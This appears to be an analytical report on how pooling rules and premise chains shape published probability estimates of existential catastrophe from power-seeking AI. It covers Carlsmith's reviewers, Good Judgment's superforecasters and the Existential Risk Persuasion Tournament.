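Including Thorstad's estimate in the combined figure is debatable. Some commenters thought his number absurd. One replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, since anyone who spreads 100% over millions of possibilities must give most of them almost nothing, but still found some of the table's figures "pretty ridiculous". However, Thorstad answered the questions, and his reasons are recognisable objections to the report. Dropping him because his answer is low would bias the result upwards, unless a rule fixed in advance also removed extreme answers at the other end. It seems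 better to report the result with and without his estimate, or to choose a pooling rule that reduces his influence.

Adding Soares causes a different problem, because his 100% for Incentives and for Catastrophe forces the geometric mean of odds for each of those premises to 100%, whatever the other nine people said. Since he was rounding, he may have meant something like 98%. Using 98% for both lowers the pool-then-multiply figure by almost a third, from 11.2% to 7.8%.

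The result also depends on the date of the table. In December 2021, the table had seven complete sets of answers, without Levinstein's or Lifland's. Multiplying the probabilities within each set before pooling gives an arithmetic mean of 8.5%, a median of 2.3% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.6%.

### Incomplete answers and stated totals

Restricting the calculation to complete answers excludes Soares, Wallace and Anonymous 2. All three gave an overall probability, so pooling the final column of the reviewers' table includes them. The calculation below treats Soares's "more than 77%" as 77% and Anonymous 2's "less than 0.001%" as 0.001%.

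| Pooling rule | Nine products | Nine stated totals | Twelve stated totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.2% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Median | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.35% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Of the three omitted reviewers, one is extremely pessimistic and two gave estimates below the median. Including them raises the mean and lowers the median, so leaving them out biases the two measures in opposite directions.

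For the same nine people, using their stated totals instead of the products of their premise probabilities raises the mean by 2.4 percentage points, almost entirely because of Kokotajlo. His probabilities multiply to 43.5%, but he stated 65%. Everyone else's total is within a percentage point of the product. Garfinkel, for example, wrote that his answers implied 0.4%. For most of the panel, the stated total repeats the multiplication, so it isn't an independent check on the result.

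Another option is to keep every usable premise answer, even from reviewers who left others blank. This adds answers from Wallace and Anonymous 2, and Soares's figure for Timelines. With the bounds again treated as exact values, the product of the arithmetic means is 5.0%, compared with 5.6% for the nine complete reviewers. But Carlsmith notes in his table that Anonymous 2 may have meant more than 0.99% for Timelines, rather than more than 99%. Using the lower figure reduces the pooled estimate to 4.4%. Carlsmith also notes that Anonymous 2 may have misunderstood Catastrophe.

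### The multiple-stage objection

Several reviewers thought the six-premise format itself pushed the numbers down. Others had suspected this when Carlsmith first shared his work. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy was the main methodological reason they disagreed about the risk.

Soares gave the most detailed version of the worry that Carlsmith's 5% estimate owed more to the format than to the evidence. Middling answers of 50% per premise produce 1.6% over six premises and 12.5% over three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

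His own answers illustrate the effect. His probabilities for the three premises, 85%, 95% and 95%, multiply to 77%. He predicted that quick estimates for the six-premise version would give a lower probability, and they gave 69%. He thought even 77% was too low, partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the premises exclude.

The main issue is how much the later probabilities should rise once we assume that the earlier premises are true. Soares argued that if the first one or two surprising steps in a story have happened, they probably have a common cause that makes the remaining steps likely too. Their happening would also be evidence that whoever wrote the list understood something about how events would unfold. Fully assuming the earlier premises would often mean giving later ones very high probabilities, so a forecaster who keeps answering 60% or 70% "to be safe" has not really assumed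 them.

A commenter on the published reviews argues that giving a premise 100% should be no more controversial than omitting it, because the effect is the same. But if forecasters think modesty rules out anything above 99%, adding ten irrelevant premises lowers the combined probability by about a tenth.

Soares was not reassured by Carlsmith's reversed version of the argument either, which asks for the probability that things go well. He pointed out that it makes survival disjunctive, since humanity survives if any one step goes well, while catastrophe remains conjunctive because it still requires every step to go badly. Answers near 50% on each of the six steps then push the probability of survival towards 63/64, so a 95% chance of survival is the same estimate as a 5% chance of catastrophe.

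Soares thought a better test would also make survival depend on several conditions all being met. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes it seriously. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers. He wanted Carlsmith to explain why multiplying the conditions for catastrophe gave a 5% risk, when an equally modest-looking case for survival could leave a 77.5% risk.

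Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive. For example, estimating the chance that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires multiplying several small probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally separates. He suggested making any hidden factor that links several premises a premise itself. He was inclined to think that even a minimal version needed about three steps: AI arrives, alignment is a non-trivial problem, and humanity fails to solve it.

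He also questioned the survival argument. The 22.5% follows only if all three conditions are strictly necessary, and he thought humanity might survive without one of them. Let s be the chance of survival when at least one condition is missing, and suppose survival is certain when all three hold. The overall chance is then

P(survival) = 22.5% + 77.5% × s.

This is 22.5% if s is zero, but about 61% if s is 50%. The conjunctive survival argument therefore depends on s, which is not in any of its three premises, much as Carlsmith's chain depends on the routes to catastrophe that it leaves out. Carlsmith doubted that those routes accounted for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

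He conceded part of the point about correlation. He had been thinking about raising his estimate for Disempowerment, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may be able to go much further. Other factors seemed to him less connected. For example, the difficulty of alignment has no obvious physical link to when APS systems arrive. The best candidate for a common cause was a fact about people, namely whether pessimists such as Yudkowsky were right about AI in general. In his summarised reply, Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but maintained that the argument for survival is conjunctive.

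Kokotajlo said in the comments that his real view was more pessimistic than the product of his premise probabilities, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel was much less worried about AI, but his result of 0.4% surprised him too, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the number of steps had biased it downwards, even if the argument really was highly conjunctive. Replacing his 0.4% with 2% would raise the nine-person geometric mean of odds from 1.35% to 1.6% and leave the median unchanged.

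Lifland objected to how the chain treats the number of people who might build dangerous systems. He thought it leads readers to ask whether one particular system, or group of systems, will take over, whereas safety requires a situation in which nobody deploys such a system, which may be much harder to achieve. For example, if each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake, there is a 65% chance that at least one will make it. Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about reaching such a situation, but he resisted Lifland's broader proposal to estimate the chance of a good future because that would include the misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI.

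### What pooling can do about the objection

Averaging does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share. Suppose every reviewer's probability for each of the five conditional premises is 92% of what it should be. Each reviewer's product is then about a third too low, because 0.92 to the fifth power is 0.66. The pooled arithmetic mean and median are also about a third too low, whether we multiply or pool first, and adding reviewers with the same bias would not help.

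Pooling can better account for Soares's idea of a common cause, at least where the reviewers disagree about whether it exists. When we multiply each reviewer's probabilities together and then take the arithmetic mean, we implicitly give more weight at each step to reviewers who considered the earlier steps likely. The table compares these weighted averages with the unweighted ones for the nine reviewers who gave complete estimates.

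| Premise | Ordinary mean | Mean weighted by earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Incentives | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| High-impact failures | 57.6% | 66.1% |
| Disempowerment | 53.3% | 73.7% |
| Catastrophe | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's combined weight rises from 22% at the start to 59% by the fifth premise, Disempowerment. If the first four premises have come true, the forecasters who expected them should get more weight, and this raises the group's probability for the fifth by 20 percentage points. Pool-then-multiply omits this adjustment, which is close to what Soares said a single forecaster should do.

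The weighting corrects only for disagreement between reviewers. If Kokotajlo also failed to condition fully, as he suspected, his answers are still too low in the calculation. The adjustment also assumes that high answers reflect a consistent picture of AI, but some people may simply prefer high numbers. The reviewers' stated totals might have provided a separate correction, but most reviewers got those totals by multiplying their answers. The organisers could have measured the fallacy by asking some people for an overall probability before showing them the premises.

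### If Timelines is already true

The Timelines premise is that APS systems will become possible and affordable by 2070. Reviewers gave it probabilities from 10% to 90%, excluding an ambiguous answer from Anonymous 2. A reader in late 2026 may want to know what follows if the premise has already come true.

In his replies to the reviewers, Carlsmith clarified what counts as an APS system. He told Aschenbrenner that it need not be general, though he had in mind something more advanced than a human-level language model. He told Garfinkel that "advanced" means relative to the world in 2021, so a system can qualify even if everyone else has since acquired better defences. A system can also qualify without being deployed.

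Read literally, the premise is fairly easy to satisfy, and it is defensible to say that the leading AI systems of 2026 satisfy it. The case is weakest for strategic awareness, meaning an understanding of what gaining power would achieve. This is harder to observe than performance on a task, and Aschenbrenner expected it to arrive well after other impressive abilities. Soares had a more demanding standard in mind, which was systems that reason deeply enough to design technologies that could overpower humanity. By that standard, there is much less reason to treat the premise as settled.

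Setting Timelines to 100% for all nine complete reviewers, and leaving their other answers alone, gives these figures.

| Pooling rule | Pool-then-multiply | Multiply-then-pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.0% | 16.0% |
| Median | 14.7% | 6.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.2% | 2.5% |

The mean could also arguably be higher. Replacing every Timelines answer with 100% treats all nine people as equally credible, although some expected APS systems and others did not. If we instead weight each person by the probability they gave to Timelines, Kokotajlo counts about three times as much as Aschenbrenner, and the mean product of the other premises rises from 16.0% to 18.1%.

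None of these figures is a 2026 forecast by the reviewers. Their answers on the later premises assumed that APS systems would arrive before 2070, which for several of them probably meant decades away. Aschenbrenner said that his long timelines were an important part of his optimism about alignment, because he expected people to have far more experience and better tools by then. Dividing out his 25% probability for the timeline premise raises his total from 0.5% to 2.1%, but his other answers still reflect the optimism that came from expecting a long delay. Soares likewise thought humanity's chances would be much better if advanced AI came after 2070. But people have learned things about alignment and about society's response to AI since 2021, and some of this may have reassured the reviewers. Only new answers from them could show how much their probabilities for the later premises have changed.

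## Good Judgment's superforecaster panel on the same premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment gave almost the same questionnaire to a panel of superforecasters, people selected for their accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The charitable FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed and reported the contract's value as $231,000. Carlsmith (2023) published the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with a spreadsheet of individual answers.

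### Two rounds of answers

Twenty-one superforecasters first worked alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. It labelled ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then posted the questions on a shared platform, where forecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their forecasts. Carlsmith understood that other superforecasters also added forecasts at this stage. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final update in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's most recent forecast, including older forecasts from people who made no changes in May.

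| Question | Median, working alone (September 2022) | Median, after discussion (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 0.3% | 1% |

The headline number, at the bottom right, is 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's original 5%. The May medians are higher than his figures on the first three premises and lower on the last three. The first four medians multiply to about 10% and his figures to 13.5%, so the panel and Carlsmith nearly agreed about the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Given such damage, however, the last two medians imply a 2% chance of existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith's figures imply 38%.

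### Why 0.2% and 1% can both be right

Carlsmith pointed out in a footnote that the May medians multiply to about 0.2%, not 1%. Both figures were calculated correctly. The 1% is the median answer to one question, while the 0.2% is the product of the median answers to six questions, which may come from six different people.

However, one coherent forecaster could not hold all seven medians. The first five imply a 0.5% probability of disempowerment, so the chain could reach only half of the headline number even if disempowerment were certain to be a catastrophe. Disempowerment is the only premise whose median could be changed alone to make the chain match the headline number, and it would have to rise from 5% to 24%.

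The gap can arise even when every forecaster is consistent, as this invented panel of three shows. For brevity, the first column of probabilities combines the first four premises.

| Forecaster | First four premises | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 40% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 1% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

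Each forecaster here multiplied correctly, so the gap between the product of the medians (0.2%) and the median overall probability (1%) comes entirely from the order of pooling and multiplying. The medians would be the same if all three forecasters answered 10%, 5% and 40%, distrusted the resulting 0.2%, and stated 1% directly. The gap would then come entirely from forecasters overriding their own products.

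A third possible cause is that forecasters joined at different times and could update some questions without updating others, so the medians for Disempowerment and the overall probability may not reflect the same group at the same time. Carlsmith's spreadsheet gives only medians for May 2023, and many combinations of these causes could produce them. Without the individual forecasts, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed to the fivefold gap.

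### The same gap, reversed

The individual answers from September 2022 are public, and in that round the product was the higher of the two figures. The product of the medians was 0.9%, more than three times the median stated probability of 0.25% (before rounding). Between the two rounds, the product fell by about three quarters while the median stated probability quadrupled. A reader who looked only at the premises would therefore conclude that discussion had reassured the panel, when the answers to the overall question suggest the opposite.

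Most of the September gap comes from whether the premises are multiplied before or after taking the median. Eighteen forecasters gave probabilities for every premise and a usable overall estimate. Multiplying each forecaster's premises and then taking the median gives 0.20%, close to the 0.25% they stated. As with the written reviewers, taking the median of each premise first gives a higher figure because forecasters placed their doubts at different steps. One AI expert gave High-impact failures 2% but Disempowerment 50% and Catastrophe 95%. Another gave High-impact failures 80%, Disempowerment 12% and Catastrophe 20%.

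Twenty of the 21 forecasters answered all six premises. The pooled figures below are new calculations from their answers.

| Pooling rule | Pool-then-multiply | Multiply-then-pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.14% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without one forecaster | 5.9% | 0.05% |

The forecaster missing from the last row is an AI expert whose answer for Disempowerment appears as 0.0%. Removing that zero does not make the geometric mean of odds usable, because other people entered 100% for Incentives, Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures or Catastrophe, which fixes the pooled answers to all four at 100%. The 5.9% is therefore the pooled answer for Timelines multiplied by the pooled answer for Disempowerment. The median was a more sensible choice for this panel than the geometric mean of odds.

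The median doesn't show how divided the panel was. Of the 18 forecasters with a usable overall estimate, 13 gave less than 1% and the other five gave between 5% and 15%. The arithmetic mean of the 18 estimates is 2.6%, ten times the median, and the three highest estimates account for almost three quarters of it. Readers have a reason to prefer the mean if they think the worried minority might understand something the others missed, and the median if they think the questions confused that minority.

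The subgroups also answered some questions very differently. On Catastrophe, the AI experts had a median of 20% and the non-experts 96.5%. Almost nobody's answer was close to the combined figure of 76.5%, since only two people answered between 50% and 95%. Yet both subgroups had medians well below 1% for the overall probability, 0.15% for the experts and 0.35% for the non-experts.

### Corrections to the data

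Carlsmith discussed a few small changes to the spreadsheet with Good Judgment and made them before publishing it. One AI expert had given two forecasts for each question, based on two definitions of strategic awareness. Carlsmith thought the double entries distorted the median, so he averaged each pair.

Averaging the forecaster's two answers to each premise is reasonable for calculating the premise medians, but it makes the forecaster's row look inconsistent. The averaged premises multiply to 0.005%, while the overall probability in the same row is 0.1%. The forecaster may still have been consistent under both definitions, since averaging one person's two opinions on each premise and then multiplying can give a different result from multiplying each set of premises first.

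The other main change concerned a non-expert whom the original data listed at 0.01% on several questions. Carlsmith read the person's written review and decided that it supported different entries: no answer for Alignment difficulty, "Less than .5%" for Disempowerment, "<.5% or 5%" for Catastrophe and "Well below .5%" overall. A median formula skips non-numeric entries like these. The correction represents the forecaster more faithfully and barely affects the result. Putting 0.01% back in all four places would lower the September median for the overall probability from 0.25% to 0.2%, and the product of the medians from 0.89% to 0.77%.

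Another non-expert's overall probability appears as "20% or around 0%". Reading it as 20% would raise the mean of the stated probabilities from 2.6% to 3.5% and give a median of 0.3%. Reading it as zero would lower the mean to 2.5% and give a median of 0.2%.

### Whether forecasters trusted their own products

In its survey, Good Judgment described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The written reviewers had not been asked this question.

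The spreadsheet has no column for the replies, but comparing each forecaster's product with their stated probability gives a partial answer. The two roughly match for 13 of the 18 forecasters. One of the other five is the expert whose two forecasts Carlsmith averaged, and the remaining four are listed below.

| Forecaster | Product of own premises | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
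| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four stated a higher number than their premises implied, as the multiple-stage objection predicts. For AI expert 4, the two numbers differ by a factor of about 700, which is hard to explain as a modest correction for bias. That forecaster may have read some of the later premises differently from the overall question, or may not have multiplied the premises' probabilities. Two of the three gave exactly 5%, Carlsmith's own estimate. If the superforecasters' survey showed them his estimate before asking for theirs, as the written reviewers' *Alignment report reviewer questions* did, they may have adjusted their answers towards it.

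The 13 matching answers are weak evidence against the fallacy, because these forecasters, like most of the written reviewers, may simply have multiplied the probabilities they gave the premises.

### The separate questions about AGI

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would arrive. Its median forecasts in May 2023 were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, the panel's median forecast was a 6% chance that, by 2200, humanity would go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed because of a loss of control over AGI.

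Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4% as an estimate of the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and that losing control of it causes a catastrophe by 2200. The estimate is imperfect because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products. It also isn't directly comparable with the headline figure of 1%, because the six-premise question stops at 2070. A catastrophe in 2090 caused by a system built in 2065 would count towards the 2.4% but not the 1%.

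The two questions also differ in what they require for a catastrophe. The six-premise question counts only catastrophes that meet every premise, including strong incentives and a trillion dollars of damage, while the AGI question requires only a loss of control. The panel also gave 80% to APS systems by 2070 but only 40% to AGI. Carlsmith noted that these answers are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he left open whether the difference justified so large a gap.

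The 2.4% figure leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070, so it is not the panel's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2200. The median probability of AGI is 20 percentage points higher by 2100 than by 2070. If the 6% risk also applied to AGI arriving between those years, the total would rise by 1.2 points to 3.6%. The panel did not forecast the risk from this later AGI. It might be lower, because people could be better prepared or because less time would remain before 2200 for a catastrophe to happen.

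### How much weight the panel deserves

Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response and gave three main reasons for not lowering it further. The arguments in the reviews he had read so far hadn't persuaded him much. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. And he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, so he had partly allowed for their disagreement. He was also reluctant to defer on Catastrophe, which he considered largely a question of philosophy and ethics. Replacing the panel's 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise the product of the May medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about the other premises.

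Carlsmith accepted that, to be consistent, he had to change his estimate somewhat. If higher numbers from the panel would have raised it, lower numbers must reduce it, by an amount that depends on how surprising they are. Suppose he had thought there was an 80% chance that the panel would be less worried than he was, and that any other result would have raised his estimate by 4 percentage points. The result he got should then lower it by 1 point, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Carlsmith made no such forecast in advance, but he thought he would have expected lower numbers.

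The case for a larger change starts with the forecasters' record. In *Superforecasters*, a white paper for Good Judgment, Karvetski (2021) reports that in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community's research arm from 2011 to 2015, superforecasters routinely placed in the top 2% for accuracy and beat many of the sponsor's targets. Good Judgment sells their forecasts and so has an interest in the claim, but the tournaments scored people against known outcomes. David Mathers, commenting on Carlsmith's post, wrote that the panel was at least mostly an outside check on organisations that had made AI risk a priority. The twelve written reviewers could not provide such a check because several of them worked on AI risk.

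Carlsmith's first reason is also weaker than it looks, as he partly acknowledged. Much of forecasting skill may be knowing how much weight to give each consideration, which a short written review may not convey. If so, a good forecaster could be right without having an argument that would persuade Carlsmith. For the same reason, a reader can't tell from the reviews whether a low estimate reflects good judgment or a failure to take an unfamiliar possibility seriously.

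80,000 Hours warns in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that people selected for their skill at forecasting near-term events may not do as well on long-term, radically novel ones. On AI in particular, the Forecasting Research Institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that participants in a separate 2022 exercise had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

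This is a good reason to discount superforecasters' dates for AGI, but it bears less directly on the 1%. Good Judgment's panel was already more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive by 2070, and increasing its Timelines median from 80% to 100% would raise the product of the May medians only from 0.21% to 0.26%. The panel's low estimate depends mainly on its belief that people would stop a dangerous AI system after a trillion dollars of damage, and progress on AI benchmarks is weak evidence about whether they would.

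## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters also took part in a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked them and subject experts about threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources, and split the risk by cause, severity and date. The questions did not form a chain of premises, so there were no probabilities to multiply and no choice between pool-then-multiply and multiply-then-pool. The organisers still had to decide whose answers to pool. Splitting the risk by cause also raised a new problem, because the separate risks ought to add up to the total.

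### Four stages, and a substitute for accuracy

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these counts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Each participant still gave their own forecast at the end, so the organisers did the pooling.

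The institute could offer prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but forecasters could not wait until 2100 to be paid. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the others' actual answers. For example, if superforecasters typically answered 0.4%, a forecaster who predicted 0.5% would beat one who predicted 5%.

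The hope is that people will think carefully about a question if they have to predict the answers of other careful thinkers. But the score directly measures only how well they predict those answers, so someone can be right about AI and still get a low score for misjudging what the other forecasters would say.

### The AI medians

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause each outcome.

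| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 0.38% and the 1% that Good Judgment's panel gave for Carlsmith's chain are estimates of different events. Carlsmith's chain ends in 2070 and includes outcomes in which billions of people survive under the permanent control of AI. The XPT's extinction question covers 30 more years but excludes those outcomes.

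The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. Most of the gap for 2100 also appears in the catastrophe question, where the ratio is almost six. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that superforecasters would put the chance of extinction at about 18%, and AI experts at 25%, if AI killed a tenth of humanity. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals think, but it suggests that the groups disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about how bad one would be.

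In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the risk of human extinction assuming that AGI, defined here as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without the assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the medians were 3% and 7%. A reader in late 2026 who expects AGI well before 2070 may find these conditional figures more useful than the headline ones, but they date from 2022, and some respondents probably imagined AGI arriving decades after that.

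The tournament's estimates for extinction from AI and extinction from all causes are easy to confuse. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that AI experts had put extinction from AI at 6% and superforecasters at 1%. Those are the medians for extinction from all causes, as he had said earlier in the interview. The mistake doubles the experts' AI figure and almost triples the superforecasters'.

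### Two groups or one

The institute reported the groups separately, so anyone who wants a single probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 has to combine them. Averaging the AI experts' median with the superforecasters' median gives 1.7% using the arithmetic mean and 1.1% using the geometric mean of odds. Both methods give the 29 AI experts the same total weight as the 88 superforecasters. The median of everyone who gave a non-zero answer, including experts on other subjects, is about 1%. Superforecasters account for more than half the weight in that calculation because more of them took part.

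Who was in the expert group also affected its median. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI risk a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project were also especially open to arguments about the end of the world. If so, the 3% overstates what AI experts in general believed, but the commenter did not measure the effect.

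Merging the groups' forecasts would make more sense if discussion had brought them closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament's results, that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers find this hard to reconcile with participants weighing evidence impartially, and easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views.

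Some participants blamed the format instead. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Limited discussion is probably part of the explanation, but longer discussion may not have helped much. In a later 22-person study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the two camps still stood at 20% and 0.12%.

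If most forecasters belong to one of two camps, a figure between them may describe hardly anybody's view, and it can hide the fact that a decision depends on which camp is right. Clancy used the tournament's biological forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the added danger from engineered viruses. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of his model, using the experts' figures, faster science is not worth the danger if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that to reach the same conclusion. He ran the model separately on each group's forecasts and explained why he leaned towards the superforecasters.

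Other decisions depend less on the choice of group. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

### Whether the causes add up to the total

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the total risk separately, so their answers can be checked against the sum of the risks from each cause. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, as Hadshar reports them. The sums were calculated for this report.

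| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total risk, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

For catastrophe, the sum of the risks from the listed causes is fairly close to the forecast total. The sum slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, because two could both happen, but correcting for this only lowers it to 7.8% if the causes are independent. For extinction, the total is more than twice the sum. Either something outside the list accounts for more than half the extinction risk, or the medians can't simply be added.

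The median estimates for individual causes of extinction may not add up to the median total, even when each forecaster's estimates add up to their own total. Suppose three people each give 1% to a different one of three causes and 0.01% to the other two. Everyone's total is 1.02%, so the median total is also 1.02%. But only one person gives 1% to any given cause, so the median for each cause is 0.01%, and the three medians sum to 0.03%.

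The arithmetic mean has no such problem. If forecaster i gives probabilities aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ to three causes that cannot both be responsible for the same extinction, then

mean(aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) = mean(aᵢ) + mean(bᵢ) + mean(cᵢ).

Here, if we pool by taking the mean, we get the same result whether we pool or add first. Correlation between forecasters' answers made the order matter for a chain of premises, but it affects only the median of a sum, not the mean.

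As with a chain of premises, the medians would be exactly consistent with each other if every forecaster held the same rank on every cause. The institute reported in its announcement that answers were highly correlated across topics. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This correlation should have kept the gap smaller than in the invented example, which leaves more of the gap to be explained by other factors.

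Causes missing from the list, including ones nobody has thought of, are an obvious possible explanation. The data are also mismatched, because the pathogen figures come from the survey after the tournament. The main tournament left those questions out because the organisers' funders were worried about spreading dangerous information. Still, the pathogen figures are too small to matter much for extinction, since multiplying both by ten would raise the sum only to about 0.58%.

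The gap is proportionally even wider for 2050. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes add up to 0.04%, while the median for total risk, which was asked separately, is 0.3%. Adding the pathogen medians for the whole period to 2100 would bring the sum to only 0.05%. AI's share of extinction risk therefore depends on which total is used. For 2100, AI makes up 81% of the sum of the causes but 38% of the stated total.

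A similar check isn't possible for the experts, because the medians for AI risk and total risk come from different groups. AI experts gave medians of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction from AI, while the medians for the total, 20% and 6%, come from a wider group of experts.

### How far another pooling rule would move the result

The individual forecasts are public, and Vasco Grilo used them to compare pooling rules across all participants, superforecasters and experts together. He first converted each person's probability of AI extinction by 2100 into a constant annual risk over the 78 years from 2023. If p is the probability for the whole period and r is the annual risk, then

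p = 1 − (1 − r)^78.

He found 163 forecasts and excluded the seven that were exactly zero. The annual figures below are his, but the conversions back to a risk by 2100 were made for this report.

| Pooling rule | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | between 3.5% and 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | about 0.4% |

The arithmetic mean of the annual risks is 22 times the geometric mean of their odds. Someone quoting the tournament could therefore use the same forecasts to give a figure close to the superforecasters' median or one above the AI experts' median.

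Converting the median annual risk back gives the median risk by 2100. A higher annual risk always means a higher risk by 2100, so the forecasters stay in the same order.

The arithmetic mean needs more care, because averaging the annual risks and converting the result to a risk by 2100 overstates the average forecast. Suppose one person thinks extinction is impossible and another gives it a 92% chance by 2100, which is roughly the highest forecast in the data and corresponds to an annual risk of 3.19%. Their average forecast is 46%, but averaging their annual risks gives 1.6% a year, which converts to 71% by 2100. This happens because the risk by 2100 rises more and more slowly as the annual risk increases.

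Putting Grilo's mean annual risk of 0.120% into the formula gives 8.9%, so the true mean of the forecasts cannot be higher than that. The highest annual risk, 3.19%, converts to 92% by 2100, and a smaller annual risk converts to at least a proportional share of 92%. The mean annual risk is 3.8% of the highest, so the mean forecast is at least 3.8% of 92%, or 3.5%. Averaging the original forecasts would show where the mean lies between these limits. Converting the geometric mean introduces less error, because most of the annual risks are so small that the risk by 2100 is close to 78 times as large. Even at its lower limit, the arithmetic mean for 2100 is at least eight times the geometric mean.

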